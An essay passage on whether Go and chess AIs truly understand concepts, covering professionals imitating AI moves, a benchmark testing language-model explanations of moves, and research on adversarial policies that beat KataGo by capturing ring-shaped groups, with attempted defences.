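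### Copying moves without knowing the reason

Journalists mostly describe professionals as copying AI. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review published a feature from Seoul called "AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think". AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves* summarises the feature as finding that study with AI has become mandatory for professionals and that their openings have grown more alike. This could be consistent with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because their data end in 2021 and players who explored new openings at first may since have settled on the same ones.

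According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), players try to copy AI moves as closely as possible, even when the thinking behind them "remains mysterious". Live in the Future quotes Lee Sedol's objection that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." Lee was more positive in a Korean news report (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*), saying that Go shows how fast people improve as they understand and learn from AI.

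How often players choose a program's moves doesn't show whether they understand the program. A 2026 report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, says that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, chooses the AI's recommended move 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. His higher rate could come from remembering more moves, understanding more of the reasons for them, or simply being a stronger player.

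Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026 shows that preparation has limits and that a player can go beyond it. He started each game with a two-stone advantage. In the first, KataGo's unusual third move surprised him so much that he felt all his preparation was gone, and he lost. He won the next two games, as Lantz recounts in *go lives*. Memorised lines alone would hardly have been enough for those wins, but three games with a handicap are weak evidence of how much of KataGo's strategy he understands.

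### Testing an explanation on new positions

To find out whether someone understands a move, we can ask for an explanation and check whether it works in other positions. Press and Golubev (2026) built such a test for language models in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. Each explanation consists of motifs, which are true-or-false statements about a position, such as "the player to move has a passed pawn". The models write each motif as a short program that a computer can check on any board.

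The researchers took 100 positions from master games, each with a best move that keeps a modest advantage and another move that loses it. Stockfish then played on from both moves to produce a range of later positions. A good motif should be true of the positions that follow the best move and false of those that follow the weaker one.

A motif can easily pass this test for the wrong reason. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good positions from the bad ones but did little to explain the advantage. Press and Golubev therefore added a third set, which they call nearby negatives. These positions also follow the best move, but the player then makes a weaker move and loses the advantage. They look much like the good positions, and in this case Black's pawn is still on d6, so the motif fails.

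The researchers gave the models four good and four bad positions, but no nearby negatives. They then tested each motif on eight new positions of each of the three kinds and scored it by the lowest of the three accuracies. A motif that is right about seven of the eight good positions and all eight bad ones, but only one of the nearby negatives, scores 0.125.

Eight leading language models scored an average of 0.079 when asked directly for general chess ideas. One of Claude Opus 5's motifs required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. It matched the positive examples but also matched every nearby negative one, so it scored zero.

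Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has a language model propose motifs one at a time over 100 rounds. A computer checks each motif on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions, and keeps those that are more common in the winning ones and don't overlap too much with a better motif. For example, the motif of being ahead in material appears in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks generally useful motifs that also fit the examples.

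BinProp raised the average score to 0.235 and improved every model's score. Claude Fable 5 went from 0.031, the lowest score with direct questions, to 0.296, the highest with BinProp. The method also improved all eight models' scores in Go, where the best score was 0.314.

These scores are still low. A program that tossed a coin for each board would average about 0.35, because each of its three accuracies would usually be near one half. Real motifs give similar answers on similar boards, so they tend to fail on a whole set at once, and one such failure makes the score zero. BinProp fails this way less often, but most of its explanations don't identify what makes the good positions good.

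This test requires an explanation to yield predictions about boards its author has not seen, including some with the same features but without the advantage. That makes it stricter than asking whether the explanation sounds plausible. A reader who already knows the best move can accept almost any true statement about the resulting position as the reason for it, much as commentators found a purpose in move 37 after AlphaGo had won.

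Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled chess players to choose between explanations without knowing which method had produced them. The players preferred the higher-scoring one 61% of the time, though the margin of error just includes 50%. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63% of the time. How plausible an expert finds an explanation is therefore a noisy measure of whether it generalises.

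A motif can generalise without describing what the engine computes. BinProp uses only Stockfish's moves and evaluations, and Press and Golubev say they don't test whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. Information from inside a network does not guarantee a better explanation either. Press and Golubev also tested an earlier method that bases its commentary on concept probes of Leela Chess Zero. It scored 0.051 with Claude Fable 5, although the model may have lost some of the commentary's meaning when turning it into programs.

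The grandmaster study had no equivalent of the nearby negatives. Every puzzle in its final phase came from a concept the player had studied, so a player who had only learned to prefer slow, surprising moves could have improved as much as one who had understood the concept. A follow-up could include similar-looking positions in which AlphaZero rejects the concept's typical move. In the example where a bishop provokes a pawn to h6, an extra black piece might guard the king so that the weakness no longer matters. Players who had only learned to prefer slow, surprising moves would still provoke the pawn, while those who had understood the concept would move the bishop straight to e3.

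## Positions where apparent understanding fails

A player who understands why a group of Go stones is safe should also be right about groups in shapes they have never seen. If a program misjudges groups in unfamiliar shapes, it may have learned something narrower than the understanding observers credited it with.

The rules of capture in Go make failures of understanding easy to check. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. It is dead if its owner can't save it. In ordinary games, KataGo judges life and death better than any person.

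### Training an opponent to find mistakes

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a program meant solely to beat KataGo. It learned much like AlphaZero, except that it played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and trained only on its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They started it against early versions of KataGo, moved on to the latest one, and then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

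The first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. This ended the game while dead stones were still on the board, and the computer rules in use counted them against KataGo. Human players would have removed them and declared KataGo the winner. The researchers therefore blocked early passing and trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training had taken. This one won by capturing a large group, and it also beat the ordinary version of KataGo:

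| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary used only 600, and it plays Go badly. It lost to a novice on the research team and ranked as a beginner across 2,300 games on a public server. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness.

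### A ring of stones

The adversary begins with a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join in a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

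KataGo's value estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of such a game, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that the estimate could stay high for many moves after the ring could no longer be saved.

A competent human would count liberties. The inner group has few and can't gain more, so KataGo can capture it and break the encirclement. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) judge in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur would defend correctly virtually every time.

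People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a team member described as an amateur in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on a public server, and beat it again after giving it a nine-stone advantage. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, had a two-stone advantage in his 2026 match against KataGo, and 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he won the second game by only 4.5 points after 299 moves.

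### Counting the same liberties twice

KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed an explanation for why it misjudges ring-shaped groups in a comment on the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information mainly from its neighbours. The network could therefore count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can travel round and add the same liberties again. If a ring has four liberties, the total could reach eight after two laps and twelve after three, so a group close to capture would look safe.

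Wu estimated that large rings in danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training does little to reward a more complicated method. He was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right.

Breaking the ring supports part of the explanation. Wu reports that the misjudgement disappears when he edits a position so that the surrounding stones no longer link up, even if the inner group is still trapped. Wang and colleagues broke one ring by changing the colour of a single stone. This changed the score by at most a point and did not affect any group's liberties or safety, or the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

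The researchers also compared the network's activations on the two boards. In layer 26, a few channels (grids of numbers covering the whole board) differed sharply. The same channels differed between the original network and one trained on rings. But the researchers didn't alter these channels to see whether the evaluation changed, so the channels may reflect the error without causing it.

### Attempts at repair

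In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of games started from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new network that ran only 32 simulations per move. But after further training against this network, the adversary won 47% of games even when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng and colleagues tested the same defence on later networks, along with two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat an adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The other replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. They trained a new adversary against each finished network. The table shows the results when the defended program ran 65,536 simulations per move.

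| Defence | New adversary's wins | Adversary's training computation, relative to the defended network's |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 78% | 467% |

All four adversaries won by capturing rings. In the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo soon beat the adversary it was training against more than 95% of the time. The next adversary changed details such as the size or position of the inner group. People find these variants equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence carried over poorly from one to another.

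The defences did make attacks harder. Another adversary beat the final network from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 simulations, but in only 4% at 4,096. More training also exposed a weakness unrelated to rings. An adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations by getting it to give away two stones in an exchange that depended on recapturing one. The recapture was illegal because it would have repeated an earlier position. The network entered the exchange even though it receives an input that marks such illegal moves.

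The transformer's failure is evidence against convolution as the main cause. Wu expected convolutional networks to count liberties twice because information in them has to travel from neighbour to neighbour. That reason does not apply to a transformer, although it could still make the same error. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds these traps. They do not rule out that a deeper transformer would avoid the failure. They also report that a network combining both designs, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was more robust than a convolutional one but still vulnerable.

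No published test appears to cover a KataGo network newer than May 2024, so it is unclear whether the current program still has the weakness. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone head start. His description resembles the ring attack, but it was a casual remark, not a test of a particular network.

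Programs other than KataGo also misjudge rare shapes. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black can live by letting White capture some stones and then capturing in return. At one point, an AlphaZero-type network put White's value at 0.99, close to a certain win. The study suggests that this pattern was too rare in the training data.

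### Stones that should make no difference

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for mistakes much closer to ordinary play. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones that changed almost nothing, usually inside territory that one player already controlled. They accepted a change only if a strong version of KataGo, using 800 simulations for each position, estimated that it moved the chance of winning by at most ten percentage points. An attack on the program's choice of move succeeded if the program then picked a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 points, even though its original choice was still good.

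In one position from an AlphaGo Zero game, KataGo correctly played to kill a group of white stones. After researchers added two irrelevant stones, KataGo instead saved four of its own stones and gave up far more territory.

A search that added up to two stones found such a mistake by KataGo's policy in 92% of games. When KataGo ran 50 simulations per move, the search found one in 68% of the 19 games tested. The search could try hundreds of thousands of altered positions per game, and one mistake was enough to count, so these figures don't mean that KataGo usually fails when someone adds a stone.

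Three amateurs checked a sample of 100 altered positions. After a short look, they agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. When given the original move as a hint, they could tell that all the sampled mistakes by networks without search were losing moves, but they could tell this for only 70% of the mistakes by programs with search.

Part of the problem is that the network also receives the most recent moves as input. In normal play, the last move often indicates where the next one should go, so an irrelevant last move can mislead the policy. Lan and colleagues averaged the policy's output over two different orders of the same moves, which reduced the attack's success rate with one added stone from 84% to 58%. So some of these errors come from a learned prior about where to reply rather than from misjudging which groups are alive.

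### A missing concept or a faulty calculation?

KataGo's failure with rings may mean that experts credited it with a concept of living and dead groups when it had learned only a collection of narrower patterns that usually give the right answer. Or KataGo may have the concept but calculate it wrongly for a rare class of shapes.

The effect of breaking the ring suggests that KataGo makes a faulty calculation. If it had only memorised many separate patterns, we would not expect one property of the position to matter so consistently. Other programs make the same error. The adversary plays at a beginner's level, yet without further training it beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. But these programs also learned by self-play, so they could share the same gaps in experience even if each had learned only patterns.

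The failed repairs suggest that KataGo relies on patterns narrower than a general method of counting liberties. Someone who discovers that they have been counting liberties twice can correct the mistake for every ring, whereas KataGo improved on the rings in its training and still lost to variants. Before the adversary settled on rings, it also beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by capturing large groups that mostly weren't rings, so KataGo's policy had wider trouble with liberties.

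Both accounts could be partly true. KataGo may have a general method that agrees with the real liberty count almost everywhere, plus narrower corrections learned from later training on rings. This fits the evidence better than either account alone, but nobody has identified the method inside the network. Researchers could look for a liberty count in KataGo's activations and check whether it is too high for rings. If lowering the count made KataGo defend the ring, that would be strong evidence of a faulty calculation. If different rings depended on unrelated activations, the narrower account would be more plausible.

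An agent can survive a trap without understanding it, just as the Hex agent could pass tests without having the concept they were meant to detect. Wang and colleagues found that an early version of KataGo escaped many traps, apparently because it often defended whether or not it needed to.

### A mistake or a different objective?

When KataGo loses to a beginner from a winning position, it plays as an agent would if it were trying to win and had badly misjudged the position. Its value estimate put its winning chances above 99% while it left the ring undefended. The loss therefore does not by itself show that KataGo was pursuing something other than a win. In the CoinRun example of goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the agents skilfully reached the wrong place. KataGo's search also rewards a larger score, but a preference for points doesn't explain the mistake, because KataGo loses many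 points when it loses the ring.

Wang and colleagues also examined ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move after 1,600 simulations. With 500,000 simulations, it preferred a winning move in eight of them. If KataGo had valued something else more than saving the ring, more search should not have changed its choice so often.

In five harder positions, however, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion simulations. Search soon corrected the errors in Leela's policy on the forgotten puzzles, but KataGo's error is in its value estimate, so it can persist through an enormous amount of search without reflecting a preference.

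Retraining can't settle whether KataGo fails to defend rings because it lacked experience or because it learned a different objective. Training on rings made it better at defending them without any change to its reward, which suggests that it had lacked experience. But more varied training also greatly reduced failures in the CoinRun agents, whose problem was the goal they had learned. Better evidence of a different objective would be a position in which KataGo left a ring undefended even though its value estimate correctly showed that it would lose the game unless it saved the ring.

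KataGo plays elsewhere while the adversary closes in, but its evaluation can recover when a single stone changes colour and breaks the ring. This suggests that the failure is not general complacency, because a complacent player would neglect other threats too. Still, someone who assumed KataGo was complacent could predict its play in these games quite well.
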